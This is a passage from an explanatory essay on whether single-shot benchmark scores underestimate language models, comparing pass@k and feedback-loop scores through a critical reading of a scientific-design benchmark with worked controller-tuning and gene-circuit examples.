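# Single-shot scores, feedback loops and what a language model can do

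## The claim, its premises and its terms

A benchmark for large language models (LLMs) is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an answer is correct. Most benchmarks give the model one attempt at each task and report the percentage it solves, which readers commonly treat as a measure of what the model can do. Some researchers think this percentage is too low, because a model that fails a task at first will often solve it a few attempts later if it is given information about what went wrong. *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks* (Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues, 2025) makes the claim strongly, saying that single-turn benchmarks "severely underestimate LLM capabilities".

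A PID controller keeps a motor at a set speed, or an oven at a set temperature, by correcting its input according to three adjustable numbers called gains. In one example task, a model must choose gains so that, after the set speed changes, the motor overshoots the new speed by at most 10 percent and settles within 2 seconds. The model proposes three gains, and a simulator computes an overshoot of 31 percent and a settling time of 3.4 seconds. A benchmark that allows one attempt records a failure. If the model instead receives those two measurements and may try again, its second set of gains might give 9 percent and 2.6 seconds, and its third might meet both requirements. These numbers are invented, but van Dijk and Vrkic (2026) set tasks of this kind in *SCIDESIGNBENCH*, a benchmark whose controller and gene-circuit tasks are the main example in the argument.

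The model's weights, the numbers set by training, are the same at the third submission as at the first. So which result shows what the model can do? The model may have been able to tune controllers all along, and the first attempt failed to show it. The simulator's feedback may account for much of the improvement. Or three tries may be better than one, with or without measurements in between. We need some definitions to tell these explanations apart.

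### Three scores

The *single-shot score* is the share of tasks that a model solves when it submits one answer per task and receives no feedback. The definition doesn't limit how much work the model does before submitting, so it may reason at length first. The term is unrelated to "one-shot prompting", which means putting one worked example in the prompt.

A model's output is partly random, and the same prompt can produce a correct answer on one occasion and a wrong one on the next. Write $x_i$ for the prompt of task $i$, $N$ for the number of tasks, and $\pi(\cdot \mid x_i)$ for the distribution of answers the model gives to that prompt. Let $V_i(y)$ equal 1 if answer $y$ passes and 0 if it fails, and let $p_i$ be the probability that one answer passes. Then

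$$\text{single-shot score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_i)}\left[V_i(Y)\right] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i .$$

*Pass@k* is the share of tasks that at least one of $k$ independent attempts solves, where no attempt has access to the others:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

With $k = 1$ this is the single-shot score. Since nobody knows $p_i$, evaluators have to estimate it, and the obvious method is slightly wrong. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, warn against measuring a success rate and putting it into the formula in place of $p_i$, because the result is biased. The bias runs downward, which matters here: an understated pass@k makes feedback look better by comparison. Their remedy is to draw $n \geq k$ answers per task, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

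$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ answers that contain no correct answer. The estimator requires every answer to be an independent draw for the same prompt, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states. Successive revisions of one answer do not meet this condition, so an evaluator cannot apply the formula to them.

*Seq@K* is the share of tasks that a model solves within $K$ successive attempts, with feedback after each failure. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, define it as

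$$\text{Seq@}K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le t \le K} V_i(Y_{i,t})\right], \qquad Y_{i,t} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_i, H_{i,t-1}),$$

where the history $H_{i,t-1}$ contains every earlier answer to task $i$ and the feedback on it. The run stops at the first success. Remove the history from the condition and the formula becomes pass@k. A procedure of this sort, in which the model submits, receives some report and revises, is a *feedback loop*, and each submission within it is a *turn*.

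Ten invented tasks show how far the three numbers can diverge. For each task, an evaluator draws six independent answers and separately runs one feedback loop of up to three turns.

| Tasks | Correct answers out of six | Single-shot, per task | Pass@3, per task | Feedback loop of three turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 6 | 1 | 1 | both succeed at turn 1 |
| C, D | 3 | 0.50 | 0.95 | C succeeds at turn 1, D at turn 2 |
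| E | 2 | 0.33 | 0.80 | fails |
| F | 1 | 0.17 | 0.50 | succeeds at turn 3 |
| G, H | 0 | 0 | 0 | G succeeds at turn 2, H at turn 3 |
| I, J | 0 | 0 | 0 | both fail |
| All ten | | 35% | 52% | 70% |

Feedback does not account for all of the doubling in the model's success between the first and last scores, because 17 of the 35 points appear under pass@3, where the model had two more draws and no feedback. Tasks G and H are better evidence for feedback, since no independent answer solved either of them. But six draws is a small sample, and a model that solves a task one time in ten will fail six times in a row about 53 percent of the time. On task E, by contrast, three independent attempts would probably have found a solution, but the feedback loop did not. This may be bad luck, or a wrong answer in the context may have pulled later answers toward it.

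A fair test of feedback therefore needs a *matched budget*, in which both methods get the same number of attempts, tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) or oracle calls. Matching one of these doesn't necessarily match the others. A loop of three turns makes the same number of attempts as three independent tries, but each later turn also includes the text of the earlier ones, so the loop normally processes more tokens per attempt.

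### What the feedback contains

The least informative feedback is only a notice that the answer failed and a prompt to try again. Because the loop stops at the first success, the feedback up to turn $t$ shows only that the previous $t-1$ answers were wrong. A model can still use this to avoid repeating those answers and to look for its mistake.

Measurements and error messages contain more information. In the controller and gene-circuit tasks, van Dijk and Vrkic return the wanted value, the achieved value, the relative error and a pass or miss for each target. For programming tasks, Yen and colleagues show the model up to two failed tests, with the function call, the expected output and the actual output. An expected output is part of the answer key, and they acknowledge that a score under such feedback measures success when the model has that information.

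A written critique may come from a person, another language model or the same model in a second role. The critic may or may not have the grading criteria, and may give instructions or only ask questions. Rontogiannis and colleagues use an "interviewer" model with access to a reference solution to write minimal hints. One of their printed examples specifies the file to edit, the loading function to call, and the dataset and configuration to load. A programmer might well give a colleague that hint, but it contains part of the solution.

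For this reason, Yen and colleagues treat Seq@K as a family of scores. A score has a definite meaning only if the evaluator states the kind of feedback, along with the tasks, the verifier, the prompt, the sampling settings and the number of attempts.

### Oracle, harness, elicitation and latent ability

The *oracle* is the simulator, test suite or grader that evaluates a submission and may report details. In the controller example, the oracle is a program that computes the motor's response. Controller tuning is *inverse design*, the search for an input that makes a known process produce a desired result. In such problems, checking a proposal is usually much easier than finding one. Other oracles are less exact, and some are language models that apply a list of criteria.

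A single-shot evaluation uses the oracle only to mark the answer, but pass@k and Seq@K depend on it more. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k scores the best of $k$ answers, picked by an oracle with prior knowledge of the tests, so the score does not apply to a user who gets $k$ answers and cannot tell which is right. They also present many independent samples as an approximation of how programmers iterate and fix bugs. Seq@K instead has the model revise its answers, which puts the oracle's output into the model's prompt.

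The *harness* is the software around the model and the oracle that manages the model's context, tools and attempts. Its settings determine whether the prompt at turn 4 includes all three earlier answers or a summary of them, and what happens when an answer is malformed. In the harness of Yen and colleagues, the prompt for turn 1 of a coding task already includes a note that this is attempt 1 of $K$ and that feedback will follow a failure, so even the first turn differs slightly from an ordinary single-shot attempt.

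*Elicitation* is the effort an evaluator makes, through prompts, tools, time or training, to bring out a model's best performance. Safety evaluators care about it because an ability they miss may appear after release. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide to automated evaluations, includes elicitation experiments as a step in the evaluation process. A developer's safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists fine-tuning (further training on the ability under test), multi-agent setups, prompt optimization and tools as elicitation methods. The present argument excludes fine-tuning because it changes the model's weights. Gains from a feedback loop look like evidence about the model as it stands because the weights stay the same.

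There is no settled answer to how much elicitation is enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes using the effort a motivated bad actor would make as the standard, but concedes that there will always be some further way to improve the score. Gringras and Salahshoor argue in *Frontier Lag* (2026) that a capability claim that omits the elicitation behind it is a claim about only one testing configuration. On that view, a report that a model scores 35 percent is incomplete unless it also states how many attempts the model had, and with what feedback, tools and reasoning.

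*Latent ability* is ability that a model with fixed weights already has but that a given test does not bring out. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) similarly describes different procedures as exposing different fractions of a model's latent behavior. This picture assumes that a model has a fixed stock of ability and that each test uncovers part of it. Much of the dispute is about whether a feedback loop only uncovers ability or also adds to it.

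### The four premises

The argument uses the gains language models make with feedback as evidence that the models are underestimated. It has four premises, and the last is also its conclusion. Each premise could be false for a different reason.

1. A model with fixed weights solves many tasks with feedback that it fails single-shot. Evidence against this would be a broad range of tasks on which success after several turns stays close to the single-shot score.
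2. The feedback causes the gain, rather than extra attempts, extra reasoning or a looser test. Evidence against this would be an equal gain from independent attempts, or from one attempt with more room to reason, at a matched budget and under the same pass rule.
3. Feedback brings out ability the model had, rather than supplying the answer or letting a blind search find it. Evidence against this would be a gain that disappears once the feedback stops giving away parts of the solution, or a simple search program, with no knowledge of the subject, that solves the same tasks from the same oracle reports.
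4. So the single-shot score underestimates the model's capability. Evidence against this would be a single-shot score that correctly predicts the model's success in the use for which people consult the score.

The third premise does not follow from the second, as a guessing game shows. Someone picks a whole number from 1 to 100. A player who gets seven independent guesses, with no replies, finds it about 7 percent of the time. If each wrong guess earns the reply "too high" or "too low", a player who always halves the remaining range finds it within seven guesses every time. The replies cause the whole improvement, since the player starts with no idea what the number is. A defender of the argument can rightly answer that halving the range is an ability that a single guess cannot show. But it is an ability to search, and it would be odd to credit the player with knowing the number. Similarly,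 a model that tunes a controller in three turns may understand how gains shape the motor's response, or it may be adjusting three numbers until the reported errors shrink.

Feedback can also make up for a fault in the task. Yen and colleagues found coding problems in their set whose tests call a function that the prompt never names. A model can pass only by guessing the name or by reading it in the feedback. If it passes after reading the name and renaming its function, its single-shot failure came from missing information. Yen and colleagues leave these problems out of their main coding comparisons. The single-shot score is arguably too low on such problems, but the fix would be to correct the prompt, and a model given the corrected prompt might need no second turn.

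The fourth premise depends on what the score is supposed to estimate. An engineer with a simulator can let the model try twenty sets of gains, so the single-shot score may well be too low for her purposes. The single-shot score is more useful than Seq@K to someone who must act on the first answer and cannot check it. Philosophical accounts of capability differ on how much help something can receive and still count as able, so evidence for the first three premises would not by itself settle the fourth.

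## The experiment behind the claim: controller and gene-circuit design

Van Dijk and Vrkic, of the company CellType, published a benchmark in March 2026 that tests whether language models can solve scientific design problems, not only explain them. Each task states a goal in ordinary language with numerical targets, and the model answers with a design in JSON, a text format that software can read. The benchmark software checks that the design is well formed and within the permitted ranges, then simulates it and compares the result with the targets, giving no credit for a good explanation if the design misses them.

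The benchmark has 520 tasks in 14 domains. In 260 of them the model designs something from scratch. In the other 260, the optimization tasks, it receives an existing design with its measured properties and must change it to meet new targets. Thirteen domains have tasks of the first kind and thirteen have tasks of the second, with 20 tasks each. Those 20 are divided equally among four levels of difficulty:

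- Level 1 has one target and a simple system, and accepts a result within 30 percent of the target.
- Level 2 has two targets and a tolerance of 25 percent.
- Level 3 has three or four targets on complex systems, with a tolerance of 20 percent.
- Level 4 includes every quantity that the simulator measures, on the most complex systems, with a tolerance of 15 percent.

Averaged over models and domains, success falls from about 45 percent at level 1 to about 12 percent at level 4.

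Van Dijk and Vrkic tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They ran each model in five settings. Design from scratch had a single-shot setting with three separate attempts per task, a 5-turn setting with three separate runs of up to five turns, and a 20-turn setting with one run of up to twenty turns. The optimization tasks had single-shot and 20-turn settings. In all five, the prompt asked for only the JSON object, and each answer could have at most 2,048 tokens.

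After each failed design in the multi-turn settings, the model receives one line of results per target, labeled PASS or MISS. A summary follows with a numerical reward, the number of targets met, whether the design succeeded overall, and an instruction to revise the design in the same format. The original goal and all earlier designs stay in the context. If the answer is malformed, the simulator does not run and the model is asked to try again. The run ends at the first success.

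The labels do not quite match the test for success. At every level, a target is labelled PASS if the result is within 20 percent of it, but the tolerance for success is 20 percent only at level 3. At level 4, a controller whose settling time is 18 percent off gets a PASS for that target but still fails the task. At levels 1 and 2, a result 22 percent off gets a MISS although it is good enough, which may lead a model with one remaining error to change a value that it should leave alone. The report also includes the relative errors and the overall verdict, so a model could detect the mismatch. If the mismatch has any effect, it probably lowers the multi-turn scores, most of all on the hardest tasks.

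### Scores at one, five and twenty turns

Not every model has results in every domain, so van Dijk and Vrkic compare the seven models on a "shared core" of ten domains. Each score is the percentage of tasks a model solved when designing from scratch.

| Model | Single-shot | 5 turns | 20 turns | Gain after turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 29.0 | 66.5 | 69.5 | 3.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 23.8 | 65.5 | 76.0 | 10.5 |
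| Sonnet 4.6 | 22.9 | 66.5 | 71.5 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 57.3 | 60.5 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.6 | 62.5 | 67.0 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.5 | 43.2 | 60.5 | 17.3 |
| GPT-4o | 12.8 | 53.0 | 55.0 | 2.0 |

Every model more than doubles its score within five turns. Sonnet 4.5 leads on single-shot design, but Opus 4.6 leads after twenty turns. Van Dijk and Vrkic take this change in ranking as a sign that using feedback is a separate ability.

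How much the gains mean depends on how the paper counts successes, and its description doesn't match its numbers. In the single-shot setting, each domain has 20 tasks with three attempts at each, and the reported scores are averages over those 60 answers. Sonnet 4.5's 1.7 percent in Controls is one success in 60. The 5-turn scores also seem to be averages over three separate runs per task, each with up to five submissions. The appendix instead defines success on a 5-turn task as the best outcome across all attempts and turns, which would give the model up to fifteen submissions. Under that definition, every score on 20 tasks would be a multiple of 5 percent, but Opus 4.6's 5-turn score in SSA is 43.3 percent, or 26 successes out of 60. The 20-turn scores come from a single run per task, so they are all multiples of 5 percent.

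If that is right, restarts do not inflate the difference between the single-shot and 5-turn columns. But the model still gets up to five submissions instead of one, and the experiment has no condition with five or twenty independent attempts without feedback.

The totals also conceal large differences between domains. The next table averages the seven models' scores in each of the ten.

| Domain | What the model designs | Single-shot | 5 turns | 20 turns |
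|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | choice of one gene to switch off | 48.8 | 83.1 | 94.3 |
| Signal Processing | digital filter | 32.9 | 51.2 | 59.3 |
| PK/PD | size and timing of drug doses | 27.3 | 81.2 | 47.9 |
| Quantum | sequence of quantum gates | 25.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Reactor | operating conditions of a chemical reactor | 24.8 | 75.0 | 83.6 |
| Heat Exchanger | tube geometry | 22.6 | 92.6 | 97.1 |
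| Alloy | composition and processing temperature | 17.6 | 33.8 | 42.1 |
| SSA | gene circuit | 17.1 | 31.0 | 54.3 |
| FBA | genes to remove from a bacterium | 6.4 | 82.1 | 93.6 |
| Controls | three gains of a PID controller | 1.9 | 18.3 | 35.7 |

In most domains, scores improve mainly within the first five turns. SSA and Controls gain 23 and 17 points after that, more than any other domain. These two domains best support the claim that a long feedback loop reveals something a short test cannot, but they are not typical of the benchmark.

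PK/PD is the only domain where the average score is lower with 20 turns than with 5. Five of the seven models score lower, and Sonnet 4.6 drops from 100 percent to 50. Van Dijk and Vrkic suggest that on some domains a single long run, without fresh starts, traps the model in a failing strategy. If the 5-turn scores are averages, however, this can't explain the drop, because the first five turns of a 20-turn run follow the same procedure as a 5-turn run, and a success at turn 3 still counts at turn 20. Six of the seven models also score exactly 50 percent in the 20-turn setting, which looks more like a difference between the settings in how half of the tasks were posed or scored than like six models getting stuck.

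This affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that "returns diminish sharply beyond 5 turns". The average gain after turn 5 is 6.5 points across all ten domains, but about 11 points without PK/PD. The gain in the first five turns was about 37 points, so returns still diminish, but less sharply than in the headline table.

### Tuning a controller

A PID controller compares the wanted output $r$ of a system with its actual output $y$ and sets the system's input $u$ from the error $e = r - y$:

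$$u(t) = K_p\, e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\, d\tau + K_d\, \frac{de(t)}{dt}.$$

The first gain, $K_p$, responds to the present error. The second responds to accumulated error and removes a persistent offset. The third responds to how fast the error is changing and usually damps oscillation. In a Controls task, the model receives a mathematical description of the system, called the plant, and proposes the three gains and, optionally, a setting for filtering the derivative. The simulator then changes the desired output from 0 to 1 and computes the step response, which is the curve of the actual output over time.

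It extracts four measurements from this curve. Montefusco's *Automatic Control Systems* defines overshoot as the maximum excess over the final value, usually expressed as a percentage, and rise time as the time the output takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of the final value. Settling time is how long the output takes to enter a narrow band around the final value and stay there. The width of this band varies by convention. Montefusco uses 5 percent or 1 percent, and 2 percent is also common. Van Dijk and Vrkic do not state which band their simulator uses. The fourth measurement, steady-state error, is the gap that remains between the desired and actual output.

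Consider a plant with the transfer function $1/(s(s+2))$, a standard textbook model of a motor that turns a shaft to a given position. In terms of time, it obeys $y'' + 2y' = u$. Use only the proportional gain, and call it $K$. Then $u = K(r-y)$, and with $r = 1$ the whole system obeys

$$y'' + 2y' + Ky = K.$$

This is a second-order system, like a weight on a spring with friction. Two numbers describe its behavior: the natural frequency $\omega_n$, which sets the speed, and the damping ratio $\zeta$, which determines how much it oscillates. Matching terms with the standard form $y'' + 2\zeta\omega_n y' + \omega_n^2 y = \omega_n^2$ gives $\omega_n = \sqrt{K}$ and $\zeta = 1/\sqrt{K}$. The lecture notes *Performance of second-order systems* give the general step response, which for this plant and any $K > 1$ becomes

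$$y(t) = 1 - e^{-t}\left(\cos \omega t + \frac{\sin \omega t}{\omega}\right), \qquad \omega = \sqrt{K-1}.$$

The curve first peaks at $t = \pi/\omega$, where it exceeds 1 by $e^{-\pi/\omega}$. With $K = 4$ the damping ratio is 0.5 and the overshoot is 16.3 percent. With $K = 2$ they are about 0.71 and 4.3 percent. *Second Order System Response (Continued)* (2024), a set of student notes, lists similar rounded values: 16 percent for a ratio of 0.5 and 5 percent for a ratio of 0.7.

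Suppose the target is an overshoot of 10 percent and a model first tries $K = 4$. The feedback reports an overshoot of 16.3 percent, a relative error of 63 percent. To try $K = 2$ next, the model needs only the fact that a lower gain reduces overshoot. That gives 4.3 percent, which is too low. Averaging the two failed values gives $K = 3$, which produces an overshoot of 10.8 percent and passes at every level.

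A model that knew the formula could also have solved it on the first attempt, without the simulator. Setting $e^{-\pi/\omega} = 0.1$ and solving for the gain gives $K = 1 + (\pi/\ln 10)^2 \approx 2.86$. Higher levels have more targets and more complex plants, and may have no such shortcut.

A second target makes the report harder to interpret. In this example, the oscillation dies away as $e^{-t}$ for every proportional gain $K$ above 1, so changing $K$ hardly affects the settling time. With a 2 percent band, it is about 4.2 seconds at $K = 2$ and 4.0 seconds at $K = 4$. If the task also requires settling within 2 seconds, the report will show a MISS on that line whatever value of $K$ the model chooses. The model has to add derivative gain, which changes the decay to $e^{-(1+K_d/2)t}$ as long as the response still oscillates, so $K_d = 2$ roughly halves the settling time. The reported error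 shows that the settling time is too long, but the model has to work out which of the three gains will shorten it, from prior knowledge or by trial.

### Designing a gene circuit

In an SSA task, the model designs a network of chemical reactions, such as one that might control how many copies of a protein a cell contains. The design lists the types of molecules, the reactions among them and the rate of each reaction. The targets are statistics of the molecule counts, mainly means and variances, and in some tasks simple measures of oscillation.

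When a cell contains only a few dozen copies of a molecule, their number fluctuates by chance. The simulator therefore uses the stochastic simulation algorithm, which Daniel Gillespie presented in 1976. *A practical guide to stochastic simulations of reaction-diffusion processes* (2007) introduces it for students. The algorithm simulates one reaction event at a time:

1. Compute the current rate of each reaction from the number of molecules present.
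2. Add the rates to get a total rate $a$.
3. Draw the waiting time until the next event from an exponential distribution with mean $1/a$.
4. Choose which reaction occurs, with probability proportional to its rate.
5. Advance the clock, change the molecule counts accordingly, and return to step 1 until the simulated period ends.

The simplest network has one kind of molecule and two reactions. Production adds molecules one at a time at a constant rate $k$, and each molecule present disappears at rate $\gamma$. Mathematicians call this a birth-death process. With $k = 20$ per minute, $\gamma = 1$ per minute and 15 molecules present, the production rate is 20 per minute and the total disappearance rate is 15 per minute, for a sum of 35. The next event comes after 1/35 of a minute on average. It is a birth with probability 20/35 and a death with probability 15/35. *Coupling from the Past for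 the Stochastic Simulation of Chemical Reaction Networks* (2021) gives the same rule for birth-death processes in general.

After enough time the counts follow a stable distribution. Let $\pi_n$ be the probability of finding $n$ molecules. In the stable state, moves from $n$ up to $n+1$ must be as frequent as moves back down, so

$$k\,\pi_n = \gamma\,(n+1)\,\pi_{n+1}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \pi_n = \frac{m^n e^{-m}}{n!}, \quad m = \frac{k}{\gamma}.$$

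This is the Poisson distribution, whose mean and variance are both $m$. *Stochastic modelling of reaction-diffusion processes* (2009) obtains it for a closely related network, in which a second chemical causes the degradation, and checks the result against a long simulation.

Suppose a task calls for a mean of 20 and a variance of 60. A model that proposes the birth-death process with $k = 20$ and $\gamma = 1$ gets a PASS for the mean. For the variance, the feedback lists a target of 60, an achieved value near 20, a relative error of about 67 percent and a MISS. If the model treats this miss like the overshoot in the controller example and raises the production rate, the variance increases, but so does the mean. At $k = 60$ the variance meets its target, but the mean is three times its target. No choice of the two rates can meet both targets, because the variance of this network always equals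 its mean.

The model has to change the network. One solution is to produce molecules in batches of $b$ instead of one at a time, as happens in cells when a short-lived RNA molecule yields several proteins before it breaks down. The mean becomes $m = kb/\gamma$. In the stable state the expected value of $n^2$ doesn't change, so

$$k\,\mathbb{E}\left[(n+b)^2 - n^2\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[n\left((n-1)^2 - n^2\right)\right] = 0, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{mean}} = \frac{b+1}{2}.$$

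Batches of five give the required ratio of 3. With $b = 5$, $k = 4$ and $\gamma = 1$, the mean is 20 and the variance is 60. The report contains nothing about batches, so a model needs some independent understanding of what makes molecule counts vary to find this solution.

Some circuit tasks don't require such an idea. Suppose the targets were a mean of 20 and a variance of 30 at level 2, where the tolerance is 25 percent. A plain birth-death process with a mean of 24 would pass, because its variance is also 24 and it misses each target by 20 percent. Success on an SSA task may therefore come from a better network or from a compromise between two errors, and the scores do not distinguish between them.

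Chance also affects the scoring, because the simulator estimates the statistics from repeated runs of Gillespie's algorithm. Van Dijk and Vrkic do not report how many runs it makes or whether it uses fixed random seeds, the starting numbers that make a simulation repeatable. For counts that are roughly bell-shaped, a variance estimated from 50 independent runs has a standard error of about 20 percent, comparable to the tolerances in the benchmark. If the seeds are not fixed, a model could submit almost the same design several times and eventually pass by luck, and it would have more chances to do so in twenty turns than in five. Fixed seeds or many more runs would remove most of this problem. Van Dijk and Vrkic announce a code release that could answer these questions, but the paper contains no link to it.

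### Results in the two domains

These are the percentages of Controls and SSA tasks that each model solved when designing from scratch.

| Model | Controls, single-shot | Controls, 5 turns | Controls, 20 turns | SSA, single-shot | SSA, 5 turns | SSA, 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.7 | 23.3 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 | 55.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 3.3 | 36.7 | 45.0 | 13.3 | 43.3 | 70.0 |
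| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 16.7 | 30.0 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3 | 35.0 | 45.0 | 13.3 | 36.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 45.0 | 18.3 | 35.0 | 45.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 3.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 21.7 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 18.3 | 15.0 | 30.0 |

With 20 tasks per domain and one run per task, each 20-turn score is quite uncertain. A score of 45 percent is nine tasks and has a standard error of about 11 points, so the ranking of the better models within either domain is unreliable. But the rise from single-shot to 20-turn scores is too large for this uncertainty to explain. GPT-5.2 solved no Controls task in 60 single-shot answers, yet solved nine of the 20 tasks within twenty turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 13.3 percent to 85 percent in SSA. These results are good evidence, in these two domains, for the argument's first premise that models solve many tasks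 with feedback that they fail single-shot.

The weaker models benefited much less. GPT-4o solved one Controls task in twenty turns, while GPT-5.2 solved nine with the help of reports in the same format. GPT-4o's SSA score after five turns was no better than its single-shot score. This suggests that the simulator's report doesn't contain the solution in a form that any model able to read it could use. The results don't show whether the stronger models know more about controllers or are better at searching.

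The single-shot scores in SSA differ little between models, with GPT-4o at 18.3 percent and Opus 4.6 at 13.3, and their standard errors are 7 to 9 points. Sonnet 4.5 scored 20 percent with a standard error of 9 points, as we would expect if it solved the same four tasks on all three attempts and always failed the other sixteen. Those four might be level 1 tasks that specify only a mean, for which the ratio $k/\gamma$ gives the answer immediately. If so, more independent attempts would add little to the single-shot score, and it would be harder to attribute the later gains in SSA to extra tries alone.

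Van Dijk and Vrkic test for blind luck with a random-search baseline that tries 20 random valid designs per task. It draws continuous values from the permitted ranges and, in other domains, picks from a prepared library of candidates. They report that it stays far below the models' 20-turn results and often fails completely in SSA and FBA, and they conclude that the models are "actively inferring productive search directions". They give no scores for the baseline. The comparison makes it unlikely that 20 random designs would do as well as the models. But random search is a weak baseline, because a model's independent answers would be better than random ones and an ordinary search program would use the reported errors.

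### The limits that van Dijk and Vrkic report

Besides reporting small gains after turn 5, van Dijk and Vrkic describe the models' revisions as "pathologically local". The models mostly make small changes to the numbers and rarely replace a failing design with a different kind. The controller example shows why this may be good enough in Controls, where small changes in the right direction often lead to a solution. In SSA, it would leave a model adjusting the rates of a network that cannot meet the targets. Yet the strongest models gained more in SSA than in Controls after turn 5, so either they do change the network at some point or many of the tasks don't require it. The paper does not measure how much the designs change between turns, so its description is an impression, though it may be accurate.

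The paper also calls FBA "highly model-dependent even with longer trajectories". In this domain the model chooses which genes to remove from the bacterium *E. coli* so that it makes more of a desired chemical. The description fits the single-shot scores, where GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 reach about 20 percent and the other five models are near zero. It also fits the 5-turn scores to some extent, which range from 55 to 95 percent. By turn 20, however, feedback has removed most of the difference between models, with six of the seven solving at least 95 percent of the tasks and GPT-4o solving 80 percent. Single-shot rankings can therefore mislead, since GPT-4o had the best single-shot score in FBA and the worst score after 20 turns.

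On optimization tasks in the nine domains compared, all seven models had lower 20-turn scores with a starting design than without one, by between 1.1 and 10.6 points. Van Dijk and Vrkic conclude that a starting design often traps the model near a poor solution.

The results by domain suggest a narrower explanation. With a starting design, Heat Exchanger scores fall from between 90 and 100 percent to exactly 40 percent for every model, and Reactor scores fall by at least 35 points for all but Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model's average score across the remaining seven domains is higher with a starting design. Scores also rise in the two domains discussed here. Averaged over the seven models, the 20-turn score goes from 36 to 56 percent in Controls and from 54 to 75 percent in SSA, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro in SSA does worse. Since seven very different models get the same score in Heat Exchanger, the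 tasks themselves may be the cause, for example if few changes can reach the new targets. The tasks with and without a starting design also differ, including in their targets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting design.

Van Dijk and Vrkic list further limits. The simulators are simplified, so a design that passes may fail in a more realistic one. They used the same sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, for all models. They leave a systematic comparison with conventional solvers, which exist for many of the domains, to later work. For PID tuning, for example, the Ziegler-Nichols rules date from 1942.

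### Training a small model on the simulator's scores

Feedback takes a lot of computation if every new task needs up to twenty simulations, so Van Dijk and Vrkic tried to train a model to succeed on its first attempt, using the simulator during training instead of when the model is used. They started from Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion weights, and trained it separately in three domains.

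The training had two stages. In the first, called supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from several thousand examples of goals with successful designs. For the task of modifying a drug molecule, a random search produced 6,428 examples, which the simulator verified and to which the researchers added artificially generated reasoning. In the second stage the model proposed a group of 32 designs for each goal, and the simulator gave each design a reward $r_k$. The training algorithm compared each reward with the rest of its group,

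$$\hat{A}_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r) + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It then changed the weights to make designs with a positive $\hat{A}_k$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The researchers kept the training goals separate from the test tasks.

Training raised the success rate for modifying drug molecules for properties such as solubility in fat from 30 to 41 percent, slightly above the best large model's 40 percent. The rate rose from 24 to 36 percent for choosing drug doses from scratch and from 42 to 59 percent for modifying molecules to bind to a protein, though the trained model still solved none of the level 4 protein-binding tasks. Van Dijk and Vrkic describe these three cases as proofs of concept, and they did not train a model on Controls or SSA.

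Both stages of training changed the weights of the 8-billion-weight model, so its much higher score afterward is no evidence of latent ability in the original. The trained model and the original share only their size and design. These gains therefore don't add to the evidence that single-shot scores are too low.

One could reasonably reply that the second stage may mainly make the model do more often what it could already do sometimes, since the algorithm can reward only designs that the model itself produces. Consistent with this, Van Dijk and Vrkic found that with groups of four, the designs were often nearly identical and the model learned nothing, whereas groups of 32 had enough variety. However, that model had already been through the first stage, which used examples from a search program. The starting scores of 30, 24 and 42 percent were also measured after that stage, and the paper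 has no score for the original Qwen3-8B. To test whether the original model already had the ability, one would have to sample many answers from it and see whether any succeeded.

The same caution applies to *SLIC* (2026), in which researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to adjust amplifier circuits over several turns with a circuit simulator. The model solved 72.6 percent of tasks on circuit layouts it had not seen in training, and between 61.9 and 71.0 percent when the researchers also changed the manufacturing technology. The results indicate that training on a simulator's feedback can produce a skill that carries over to new circuits, but they don't measure how much of that skill the model had before training.

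## Whether the gain from feedback appears on other tasks

The first premise is about many tasks, but controller and gene-circuit design are only two domains of one benchmark. Testing the premise more widely is complicated because researchers use "multi-turn" to mean two different things. In *revision*, the model works through a feedback loop on a fixed task, as in Van Dijk and Vrkic's experiments. In an *unfolding conversation*, the user adds or changes requirements from one message to the next and may never say whether an earlier answer was right. The model is revising if an engineer asks for controller gains that keep the overshoot below 10 percent and reports the overshoot of each attempt. The conversation is unfolding if she asks for a controller, mentions the overshoot limit in her second message and switches to a heavier motor in her third.

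A revision loop starts with a nearly ordinary single-shot attempt and stops at the first success. Apart from chance, its score therefore can't be lower than the single-shot score, and the only open question is how much higher it is. When a user reveals a request gradually or changes the goal during a conversation, the model may do worse than if it had received the whole request at once. Such a drop doesn't contradict the first premise, because nobody told the model how its answers failed, but it does bear on the fourth, since people often use models this way.

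### Revising engineering designs

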